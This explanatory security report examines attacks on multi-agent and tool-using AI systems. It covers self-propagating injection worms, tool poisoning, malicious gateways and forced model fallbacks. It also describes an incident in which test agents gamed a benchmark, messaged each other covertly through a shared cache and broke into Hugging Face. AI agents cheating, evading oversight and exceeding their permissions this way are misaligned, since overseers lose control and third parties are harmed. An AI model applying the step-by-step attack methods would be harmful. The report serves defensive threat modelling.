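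Lee and Tiwari's attack also spreads through messages between agents. They planted an instruction in an email, PDF or web page. It told the first agent to do its part of the attack and copy the whole instruction into its output, so that the next agent would do the same. The instruction could give agents different jobs, such as fetching records from a database or writing code to send them out. When agents shared only part of the message history, a non-copying version rarely got past the second agent. When they shared all of it, that version sometimes stole data more successfully than the copying one, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task that it could get wrong.

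When one agent summarises a task for another, the summary can leave out the evidence that something is wrong. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, call this telephone-game drift. In one of their scenarios, a user asks for a reply to Bob's email and a look at the link in it. After one handover, the task is described as checking a product link. Later handovers say that the page needs Amazon credentials, and then that someone should enter them. Each version is a fair account of the one before, but the summaries stop mentioning that the link came from an email. At the support desk, "this stranger asks us to attach the internal price list" could become "the customer needs the price list" in the same way. Drift sometimes hinders the attacker instead. In another scenario, an agent summarised a forum post without reading the body, so the instructions planted there never reached the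 other agents.

Memory lets an instruction outlast the conversation that introduced it. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of up to 50 agents, each with its own memory, that met in random pairs. Before speaking, an agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and a language model assigned the importance score. GPT-4o gave a malicious instruction an average of 1.94 out of 10 for importance, but gave it 10 every time when the instruction also asked for the top score. The instruction soon died out among the agents without that request, whereas with it the instruction reached all 10 agents in a small town in about 5 turns and all 50 in a large one in about 11.

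Later work studied real agent software instead of simulated towns. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports self-copying attacks that spread over several hops between unmodified copies of OpenClaw, in 2,250 trials with five models on a controlled testbed. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that crosses between different agent frameworks through files that agents save and later reload. A poisoned file is harmless until an agent loads it into its prompt. The paper concludes that reading can be more dangerous than writing, whereas the usual concern is who may change a file.

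Delegation splits up the information available to an agent, even when the same agent does both parts of a task. Malla and Siby had a file-handling agent download a customer's session data and return control to the agent that had requested the download. When the file handler later received a request to upload the file to an outside site, it no longer had the record that the file contained secrets.

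### WebMASLab: one agent against several

None of these attacks shows that several agents are riskier than one, because a single agent might have failed in the same way. To compare the two, Malla and Siby built a test environment called WebMASLab and published the results in August 2026. They kept the user's task, the tools, the browser and the model the same, and changed only whether one agent or a team did the job. The team had a dispatcher, a credential manager with sole access to saved passwords, and five specialists that could delegate to each other. The attacker controlled only web content.

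They staged three attacks:

- **Phishing.** The user asks for a reply to an email and a visit to its link. The link leads to an imitation Amazon login page at ebuy.shop, and the attack succeeds if the page receives the user's real Amazon username and password.
- **Session theft.** An online checkout fails with an error, and the user has said to look for fixes online. A planted forum post recommends uploading the session data, which would let someone else act as the logged-in user, to a "validation" site that the attacker runs.
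- **Delegation loop.** A review site asks the visiting agent for its role and demands that a second agent verify it. Another site then tells the second agent to hand a task back to the first. Each agent is now waiting for the other, and the run crashes.

Each combination of model, architecture and condition had 12 trials. The three conditions were ordinary instructions, instructions with added security warnings, and a mode in which agents plan before acting. The table combines these conditions, so each figure covers 36 trials. The table counts only complete leaks or crashes.

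| Model | Phishing, one agent | Phishing, team | Session theft, one agent | Session theft, team | Delegation loop, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% | 50% |

The effect of architecture depended on the model. In the phishing test, three of the four models gave away the password almost every time, whether they worked alone or in a team. The single agents could see the whole task, so full visibility was not enough to prevent the leak. GPT-5.4 mostly resisted when working alone, but its team leaked the full credentials in 69 per cent of trials and part of them in another 6 per cent. In the session theft test, Sonnet 4.6 was the model that did much worse as a team.

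With GPT-5.2, by contrast, the team lost session data less often than the single agent. Malla and Siby read the logs of the 26 runs in which the theft failed, nothing leaked and the GPT team raised no alarm. In 22 of them, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. Much of the team's apparent caution was therefore incompetence, which would also hinder legitimate work, and a more capable team might lose this protection.

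Under ordinary instructions, the delegation loop succeeded in 100 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5, 83 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 58 per cent on GPT-5.4, an average of 80 per cent. The average over all three conditions was 67 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 never crashed, and it warned the user of the manipulation in 92 per cent of trials. However, under ordinary instructions and in planning mode, it had already disclosed its role to the first site every time, which a subtler second site might have exploited.

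Malla and Siby ran the delegation loop only on teams, because a single agent has no other agent to delegate to. The loop therefore demonstrates a new kind of failure, but it doesn't show that a team handles the same threat worse than one agent does. The crash also comes from the way one framework, CrewAI, handles delegations that are waiting on each other. A framework that detected such cycles should be able to end them more gracefully.

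Added security warnings provide the clearest support for the claim that teams lose context. In the session theft test, the warnings cut the attack success rate to zero for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 working alone, but both models' teams still leaked. Single agents given the warnings often never opened the planted post, while teams given them opened it about as often as before. The rate also fell to zero for Sonnet 4.6's team, however, so the loss of context isn't inevitable.

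These results cover only four models, one team design and a closed set of websites, so they can't show how much risk adding agents creates in general. They suggest that developers need to test the specific model and arrangement they will use, and test again when either changes. Developers should also measure more than the success rate. GPT-5.4 withheld the password in 57 per cent of its phishing trials but warned the user in only about 1 per cent, so even a failed attack would usually go unnoticed.

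### Misuse spread across providers

In the cases so far, someone owned the whole workflow and could redesign it. An attacker can also assemble a workflow from models that belong to different companies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who gives the difficult but harmless parts of a job to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't.

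One experiment asked models to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw, and tested them over 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3 per cent of the time at best, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Llama 2 70B did no better than 3 per cent when the task was split in two and it did both parts, so combining models mattered more than splitting the task. The gain varied a lot with the weaker model. Pairing with Claude 3 Opus raised Mixtral's success rate from 25 to 31 per cent, and Llama 2 13B's only from 0 to 4 per cent. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw, which is less reliable than having a security expert check.

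Better refusal training for the strong model would not have prevented this attack, because that model was asked to write a sound program. The attack didn't require trust between the models, since the attacker passed their outputs between them. No monitor can read everything when no single company holds all the records.

Providers have seen parts of this pattern in practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking malware developers who, after ChatGPT refused their direct requests, asked for separate building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. Another group used ChatGPT for phishing and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. The requests can be mundane, as in OpenAI's *June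 2026 Threat Report* (2026), where accounts running an influence operation had ChatGPT extract usernames and format data for worksheets.

These cases are weaker evidence than the experiment. OpenAI could not confirm what the malware developers did outside its service, and found no sign that its models gave them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. A provider's failure to find misuse is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found no malicious activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its models with the strongest safeguards. That is encouraging about openly harmful requests, but such a search could easily miss a harmless-looking fragment.

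Companies that each see only part of an operation can see more of it by sharing their findings. OpenAI used Anthropic's published account of one influence operation to link the operation to an actor it had banned the year before.

### An attack with no outside attacker

Triedman and colleagues assume that a system's agents are benign until hostile text reaches them, as do Malla and Siby. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, although no outsider had told them to. The main account of how they did it is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff wrote the report with a colleague from Redwood Research.

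OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the others. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat. All the agents installed software through Artifactory, an internal package repository with a shared cache. On 8 July one agent started leaving messages there by creating directories, which required only permission to install packages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

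Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its answers. They also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they began to look for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for the platform exposed on the internet, and early the next day it found that a malicious dataset could make the platform's server reveal its files. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

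The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR attributes their participation to a belief that it would help the group cheat and to a general tendency to help other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

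Many agents were trying to cheat before they had any contact with one another, so this was not a case of safe components forming an unsafe whole. But connecting them made the problem much worse. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Nobody ran the same agents without the message board, so how much worse it made the problem is a matter of judgement.

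The incident also bears on whether one agent can be relied on to stop what another lets through. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a single internal OpenAI model did most of the work, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Hundreds of copies of one model are hardly independent reviewers. After some agents impersonated others, the agents adopted cryptographic signatures, which could establish who had sent an assignment but not whether anyone should carry it out. No one outside the group stepped in early either, because OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

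METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

A threat model should now include compromises that an agent starts itself, as well as those that start with an outsider's text. An agent might do this perhaps because its task is impossible and it is looking for another way to pass. The model should therefore list every agent as an entry point and every service that two agents share as a channel. A hurried diagram of the ExploitGym runs would have shown a connection from each sandbox to the package repository but none between sandboxes. Asking who could write to the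 repository's cache and who could read from it would have revealed the missing connections between sandboxes.

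## Flaws in the connections between components

The ExploitGym agents communicated through a connection that was not on the diagram. Connections that are on it can also be unsafe, even when the component at each end works as its developers intended. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web applications built on language models. The application converts text into lists of numbers so that a database can search the text by meaning, and someone who intercepts the numbers can reconstruct personal details from them. The survey attributes this failure to how the web page, the model, the database and the retrieval interface interact, and warns against analysing such flaws only at the level of the model.

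### What counts as an integration vulnerability

An integration vulnerability is a flaw in how two components connect. To identify one, a reviewer can first check each component alone against its own specification. Any fault found this way is an ordinary bug. If every component passes but an attacker can still cause an outcome the owner wants to prevent, the type of flaw depends on the repair needed. If the repair has to change what crosses the connection, or which side checks it, the flaw is an integration vulnerability. If removing a permission is enough, the problem is excessive access.

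A bug inside one tool is the easiest case. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an MCP server for WhatsApp that took commands without a password from any program running under the user's account. Such a program could send messages as the user and read any file the user could open. A reviewer could find both faults by reading that one tool. Even so, leaving out the password makes some sense if the developer assumes that the other programs on the computer are trustworthy.

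A tool that works correctly can still have too much access. Suppose the support desk's upload tool publishes exactly the file it receives, but its credential also lets it delete the whole download page. The company should narrow the credential, but it doesn't need to change the connection. Excessive access often makes an integration vulnerability more damaging, so one incident may involve both problems.

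The hardest case is when two components are each correct, but their developers made different assumptions about who validates the input. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49468* describes such a case in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies can run themselves. LiteLLM's authorisation check identified the requested page from a web address that a software library had partly rebuilt from the Host header, a line in which the caller names the site. The web framework chose the page by another method. A caller could forge the header so that the check assessed one page while the framework opened another, such as a protected management page.

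OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) rates a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway 9.5 out of 10, yet most installations were safe because a component in front of the gateway, such as a reverse proxy, rejected forged headers. A company running the same version of LiteLLM without such a component could be open to strangers.

The classification depends on where the reviewer draws the component boundaries. A company that installs LiteLLM will probably treat it as one component and call this a bug, while LiteLLM's developers would see a mismatch between two parts. Both descriptions are reasonable. In practice, it matters more that someone is responsible for comparing the two parts.

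Sometimes a connection is unsafe even though neither component is at fault. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* concerns a Slack MCP server, since abandoned by Anthropic, that let agents post messages. Slack normally fetches any link in a message to show a preview. If instructions in a malicious document led the agent to post a link with confidential text in the address, Slack's request would send that text to the attacker's server. Restricting the agent to a private channel wouldn't prevent this. Link previews were harmless while people wrote the messages, but they could leak company data once the messages could also come from an agent that reads strangers' text.

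### Tool descriptions

The host sends the model a list of tools, along with the description that each tool's MCP server supplies. A developer would regard the description as documentation, but it becomes part of the model's prompt. Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model in a tool's description. The security firm Invariant Labs introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025).

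Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to two servers, an honest one for WhatsApp and one run by the attacker. It works like this:

1. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a fact of the day. Its description is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. The next time the server starts, it supplies a different description. The host doesn't tell the user about the change. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull.
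3. The new description tells the model to redirect any WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and to include the user's recent chats.
4. The user asks the agent to send an ordinary message, and the agent calls the honest WhatsApp tool with the altered recipient and text.
5. The host asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows an unfamiliar phone number and what looks like a short greeting, because the rest of the message is out of sight to the right.

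The third step is an example of shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. The agent never has to call the fact tool, and the two servers never communicate. Sandboxing the attacker's server therefore doesn't stop the attack, because only the description has to reach the model.

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack that uses a tool description to make the model forward the whole conversation so far, but only after a common phrase comes up. An attacker could also choose a trigger that resembles an access key or the name of an internal project, so that the theft happens only when the conversation contains something valuable.

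Invariant Labs also carried out the WhatsApp attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a message containing the instructions. This leaked only contacts, and they had to rewrite the text to imitate the format of the tool's output. They found this slightly harder than poisoning a tool description and suggested that models may give tool output less authority, but Paul and Nandy later found almost equal success rates for both methods. Invariant Labs reported no success rate, so their demonstration shows that the attack was possible in 2025 but not how often a current model would follow the instructions.

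Reviewing the WhatsApp server's code would not have revealed the attack, because that server has no relevant fault. Reviewing the fact tool at installation would have shown the harmless description. To catch the attack, someone has to compare each description with the approved version every time a server starts. They also have to read all the descriptions together, as the model receives them, to find any that mention another server's tools.

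### Transport

Before a tool runs, other software has to receive the request, identify the caller and decide which account to use. The flaw Schneider cites in mcp-atlassian was in this layer. This MCP server connects agents to Atlassian's Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track tasks and keep documents. The US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026), dates from 10 March 2026.

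The flaw allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address of the attacker's choice. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2621* (2026) explains how. The server could work for several customers at once, so it let each request specify its own Jira address in a header. An attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends a request with an address in that header and any made-up text in place of a Jira token, leaving out the usual authorisation header.
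2. The code that receives the request stores the address without checking it.
3. A second piece of code uses the stored address to set up a connection to Jira.
4. The new connection immediately contacts the address to find out whose account it is using.

The attacker needed no account, only a network route to the server, which by default accepted connections from other machines on the network. The request in the fourth step comes from inside the company, so the attacker could use it to probe databases and other internal services. On a cloud machine, the attacker could send the request to the metadata service, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.

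The advisory demonstrates only the outgoing request and describes credential theft as a possibility. Whether the theft would work depends partly on the metadata service, because stricter versions reject plain requests like this one. The advisory also describes a less noticeable use of the flaw. Once the attacker's address was in place, later tool results in that session came from the attacker's machine, so the attacker could send the agent instructions as Jira data.

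Version 0.17.0 fixed the flaw by checking the address before making the request. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) described a way around the fix. The check looked up the IP address behind the host name and confirmed that it was public, but the server looked up the name again when it made the request. An attacker who controlled the name could return a public address for the check and an internal one for the request. Version 0.22.0 fixed this.

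According to the advisory, the original flaw was "invisible to tool-level code analysis" because no tool contained it. A team could have read every Jira function and tried malicious arguments on each without finding it. Tracing values from the edge of the network to each outgoing request would have shown that a stranger could choose the destination. Anyone reviewing the repair also needed to compare the address the server checked with the address it contacted.

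As of the July 2026 version of MCP, the tool's name appears in a header as well as in the body of the call. If a gateway checks the name in the header but the server runs the tool named in the body, a caller could get a forbidden tool past the gateway by putting a permitted name in the header. A reviewer should confirm that the server rejects calls in which the two names differ.

### Delegated access

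OAuth is a standard that lets someone give an application access to their account on another service without sharing a password. The service shows a consent screen, and if the user agrees, the application receives a token with scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". Usually, anyone who presents the token can use it.

Scopes are often broader than the job requires. If a service's only read permission covers all files, an assistant that needs one folder gets access to every folder. Access also tends to outlast its purpose, because many applications can keep renewing it until somebody revokes it. A token meant for one service may work at another that doesn't check the token's intended recipient, and a component that passes tokens along may let in callers it hasn't identified.

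OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) gives an example of the last problem in LiteLLM, which can act as a gateway to MCP servers as well as to models. Callers normally needed a LiteLLM key, but the gateway could also pass on an OAuth token intended for the server behind it. When the LiteLLM key check failed, the code for passing on tokens could replace the failure with an empty identity and let the request continue. A stranger with an invented token could then list and call the company's tools. It is reasonable to reject a bad key, or to pass on a token that the server behind the gateway will check. The flaw arose where the code for passing on tokens took over from the key check.

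The theft from Salesloft's Drift in August 2025 shows how much damage stolen tokens can do. Drift was a sales chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. Google's threat intelligence group found that attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to export data from those companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. The group knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

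By the test above, this was mostly identity-based movement with excessive access, not an integration vulnerability. Salesforce accepted valid tokens with the permissions its customers had approved. The connection also contributed, because the tokens still worked when someone other than Drift presented them. Each customer could have reviewed its own Salesforce settings and found nothing wrong. The exposure would have been visible in a list of the outside companies that held working tokens, what each token could read, and where it would work.

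ChatGPT's workspace agent builder lets employees create agents by describing them. The agents can use connectors to services that the employee has already authorised, such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found a flaw, disclosed in July 2026, that allowed a web link to supply the description without a stolen token. If an employee clicked the link while logged in, the builder opened and automatically submitted a prompt hidden in the web address.

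The Decoder reports that in Zenity's demonstration, the prompt gave the builder a numbered list of tasks. The builder attached every existing connector except those based on MCP, changed the approval setting for reading, writing and deleting to "Never ask", and published the agent. The agent then took orders from the attacker every five minutes. The attack required the employee to have access to workspace agents and at least one authorised connector. No new consent screen appeared, because the employee had already approved the connectors for another purpose.

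SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* classifies this as a form of cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link or page makes someone's browser send a request to a site where they are logged in. The site carries out the request because the session is valid. The builder was a confused deputy, because it had the employee's authority but could not check whether the employee had written the prompt. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Until then, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), every organisation using workspace agents was exposed.

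An audit of OAuth permissions would have missed this flaw, since the employee had approved every connector and scope. A red team that tested the finished agents for prompt injection might also have missed it, because the attack happened while the agent was being built. Ordinary web security testing would probably have caught it, since testers have long checked whether opening a link can change anything in a logged-in account. Here, opening a link could create an agent with all the employee's connections and no approvals.

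### Model gateways

Developers have good reasons to use a gateway. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists key management, lower costs, fallbacks, a choice of models and a single format for all of them. Researchers mostly call these services routers or relays, whether or not they choose the model.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains why a gateway is also a risk. Encryption protects the traffic on each side of the gateway, but the gateway must decrypt it, so it holds every prompt, answer and tool result as readable text, alongside the providers' keys. Someone who controls the gateway can copy all of this and can also change a tool call on its way back. The agent will run the altered call with its own permissions.

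In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid gateways from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. They sent a coding agent's traffic, containing decoy credentials, through each gateway. One paid and eight free gateways injected malicious code. Seventeen touched the decoy cloud credentials, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key had passed through it.

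Some of the malicious gateways were built to avoid detection during testing. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a summary of the full paper, reports that one gateway behaved normally for its first 50 requests. Another attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, on projects in two particular programming languages. The researchers may have missed other malicious gateways whose triggers they didn't set off. However, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it excluded the gateways that large companies buy under contract. The finding that about 2 per cent of gateways injected code therefore applies to a cheap and loosely supervised part of the market.

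An honest operator can also send traffic through a compromised service without knowing it. Gateways buy access from each other, so a request may pass through several, and the customer chooses only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy gateways. Other operators began to use them, and the decoys handled about 2 billion tokens of traffic. This traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval, so an attacker could have run a malicious command by altering a single tool call.

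*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 paid services offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because if 9 in 428 gateways inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65 per cent of the time. The test requests were also isolated and harmless, with no credentials to steal, so they might not have provoked an attack.

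They did find other discrepancies. Four services returned tool calls after the request had disabled tools, though none did when retested 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The extra tokens could be an accounting difference or text added to the prompt, and a customer can't tell which. At least one service charged for them. Answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the ten that cost the same or more, but with so few services, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

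Running the gateway in-house removes the untrusted operator but leaves the keys in one place. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a LiteLLM flaw that let any authenticated user make the gateway send a request, with the company's provider key attached, to an address the user chose. LiteLLM checked requests for dangerous settings but missed some, including ones nested inside other fields. The settings involved included the list of fallback models. At the support desk, anyone who obtained the reader agent's gateway credential could have used this flaw to take the keys for both providers, even though the reader has no tools.

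An attacker can also reach a self-hosted gateway through the package that installs it. On 24 March 2026, somebody published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. The attacker appears to have skipped the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly, as with the altered version of Cline. The added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's.

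PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions before staff quarantined the project 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's account puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Automated builds would have made many of the downloads, so the number of affected companies is unknown. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Customers using LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it specified exact versions.

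FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes hundreds of bots flooding the public GitHub discussion of the attack, which FutureSearch was the first to report to PyPI. According to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign had already moved through several other projects before litellm, and three days after litellm it reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Datadog advises anyone who installed the altered versions to treat every credential on that machine as exposed.

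*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that LiteLLM's malicious code was in the published packages but not in the source code on GitHub. Reading the source would therefore not have revealed the attack, but comparing it with the package would have, as would checking that the release came from the project's usual build process.

No comparable check exists for tool calls that pass through a third party's gateway. A short trial would have missed the gateway that waited for 50 requests. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads and packages from outside an approved list. In a synthetic test, it stopped every injected command and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew about the filter could get past it every time. They propose that providers sign each tool call so that the agent can verify it before running it, but they found no major provider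 that did so. Signing would not stop a gateway from copying prompts, because the gateway reads them before the provider signs the answer.

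## Falling back to another model

The support desk's gateway can switch to a second model, so customers still get replies during an outage. But the second model then reads the strangers' text, while the planner keeps the same tools and permissions.

Four kinds of event commonly trigger such a fallback. In an outage, the main model returns an error or nothing at all. In an overload, the provider is running but turns requests away, often because the customer has used up its allowance for that minute. A cost limit moves the workflow to a cheaper model once spending reaches a set amount. A safety refusal occurs when the model, or a filter in front of it, declines to answer. (Routers and cascades also move requests between models, but as part of normal operation, and an agent that replans after a tool fails improvises a fallback that nobody designed.)

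| Trigger | How a stranger might cause it at the support desk | What the company would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Hard to cause, though an attacker could wait for one | Errors from the first provider |
| Overload | Send enough tickets to use up the desk's allowance | Rate-limit errors and a rush of tickets |
| Cost limit | Attach very long files, which cost more to process | Spending that reaches its limit early |
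| Safety refusal | Write text that resembles a forbidden request | Possibly nothing, if the refusal looks like a normal response |

A safety refusal is probably the easiest for a stranger to cause, because it may take only one ticket.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a safeguard is unavailable, a system that fails open continues without it, and a system that fails closed stops. If the support desk's scanner crashes and the upload tool publishes files anyway, the desk has failed open. If the tool instead holds every file until the scanner is back, the desk has failed closed and customers have to wait.

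Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for failing closed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should deny access unless a rule specifically allows it, partly because people are more likely to notice the resulting mistakes. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that blocks access tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

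The same reasoning applies to a gateway's settings. Suppose the company lets the backup model handle everything except a list of sensitive tasks. A sensitive task left off the list goes to the backup without anyone noticing. If the company instead lists the tasks the backup may handle, a forgotten task gets stuck, so someone notices the omission.

Failing closed lets an attacker who only wants to stop the desk do so by triggering the failure. The company could choose separately for each step whether to fail closed. The reader can only summarise, so it could continue on a backup model with little risk. The planner can open internal documents and request uploads, so waiting might be better.

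Switching to a backup model is a less clear-cut case of failing open than skipping a scanner, because the backup has some resistance to attack. The workflow fails open only to the extent that it relied on protections in the first model that the backup lacks.

### POODLE and downgrade attacks

A downgrade attack forces a system onto a weaker option that it supports but would not normally use. *This POODLE Bites* (2014), by Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google, describes a well-known example. Web browsers at the time encrypted their connections with the TLS protocol, but most still supported its 1996 predecessor, SSL 3.0. Some old servers handled newer protocol versions badly, so when a connection failed, browsers retried with an older version.

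The attack took advantage of that courtesy:

1. An attacker who controls the network, such as a public Wi-Fi point, blocks the browser's attempts to connect with TLS.
2. The browser assumes that the server is old and retries with earlier versions until it reaches SSL 3.0.
3. A script on a web page makes the browser send many requests to a site where the victim is logged in. Each request contains the cookie that proves the login.
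4. The attacker copies an encrypted piece of the cookie over the padding at the end of each message. SSL 3.0 barely checks padding, so the server accepts the altered message about once in 256 tries, and each acceptance reveals one byte of the cookie.

The browser and the server both supported a better option throughout. Only the first step forced the downgrade, and for that step an attacker needed to be able to make connections fail but didn't need to know any cryptography.

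One remedy was to remove SSL 3.0. Möller and colleagues also recommended that the browser add a marker when it retries with an older version than its preferred one. A server that supports a newer version can then refuse the connection because the downgrade was unnecessary. A gateway could do something similar by recording why it switched models and checking that reason against other evidence, such as whether the first provider is responding to other clients.

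The comparison with AI fallbacks is limited because SSL 3.0 was weaker than TLS, whereas a backup model may be at least as hard to mislead as the main one.

### The risk when an attacker can force the switch

Some invented figures show how much the cause of the switch matters. Suppose prompt injection succeeds 1 per cent of the time on the main model and 10 per cent on the backup, and 2 per cent of requests fall back. If attacks are no more likely than other requests to fall back, the average risk per attack is

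0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.98% + 0.20% = 1.18%

The backup adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to the attack success rate when it handles 2 per cent of requests, as it does in ordinary traffic. An attacker who can force the switch every time succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and one who can force it half the time succeeds 5.5 per cent of the time.

The gap widens when the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, 15 of them give about a 16 per cent chance of at least one success at the average rate and 79 per cent at the backup's rate. Improving the main model helps little. If attacks on it succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, the average would drop to 0.69 per cent, but an attacker who could force the switch would still succeed on 10 per cent of attempts.

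The calculation treats the backup's 10 per cent as fixed, but the text that forces the switch might also trigger another safeguard or lead the backup model to treat the input as suspicious. If the backup resists injection better than the main model, forcing a switch lowers the attacker's chance of success.

### How Claude's fallback works

Anthropic has documented in unusual detail a fallback triggered by safety refusals. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same very capable models, but Fable is for general access, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request, an older Claude Opus model can answer in Fable's place.

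In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. Developers who use the API, the interface through which software calls the model, have to opt in. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can accept the company's recommended backup for each type of refusal or name up to three models of their own, which the API tries in order. The recommended backups for Fable models, as listed in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, are these:

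| What the classifier flags | Backup |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | None; the request is blocked |

The model that a flagged request falls back to can change. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic sent flagged cybersecurity requests, flagged biology requests and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities to Opus 4.8. A team that tested its workflow with the recommended backup in June may therefore have a different one now. Naming the backup explicitly avoids this. Some backups also have fallbacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 can fall back to Opus 4.8, and that biology requests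 to the newer Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5.

After a conversation falls back to another model, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it, provided they still have fallback enabled. The API stores a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the conversation so far, rather than the text itself. The record applies only to that conversation, so a ticket that caused a switch would not move the support desk's other tickets to the backup. But the switch could affect later steps of a long task, including steps unrelated to the flagged text. Anthropic describes the record as best-effort, so the original model may also return without warning. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

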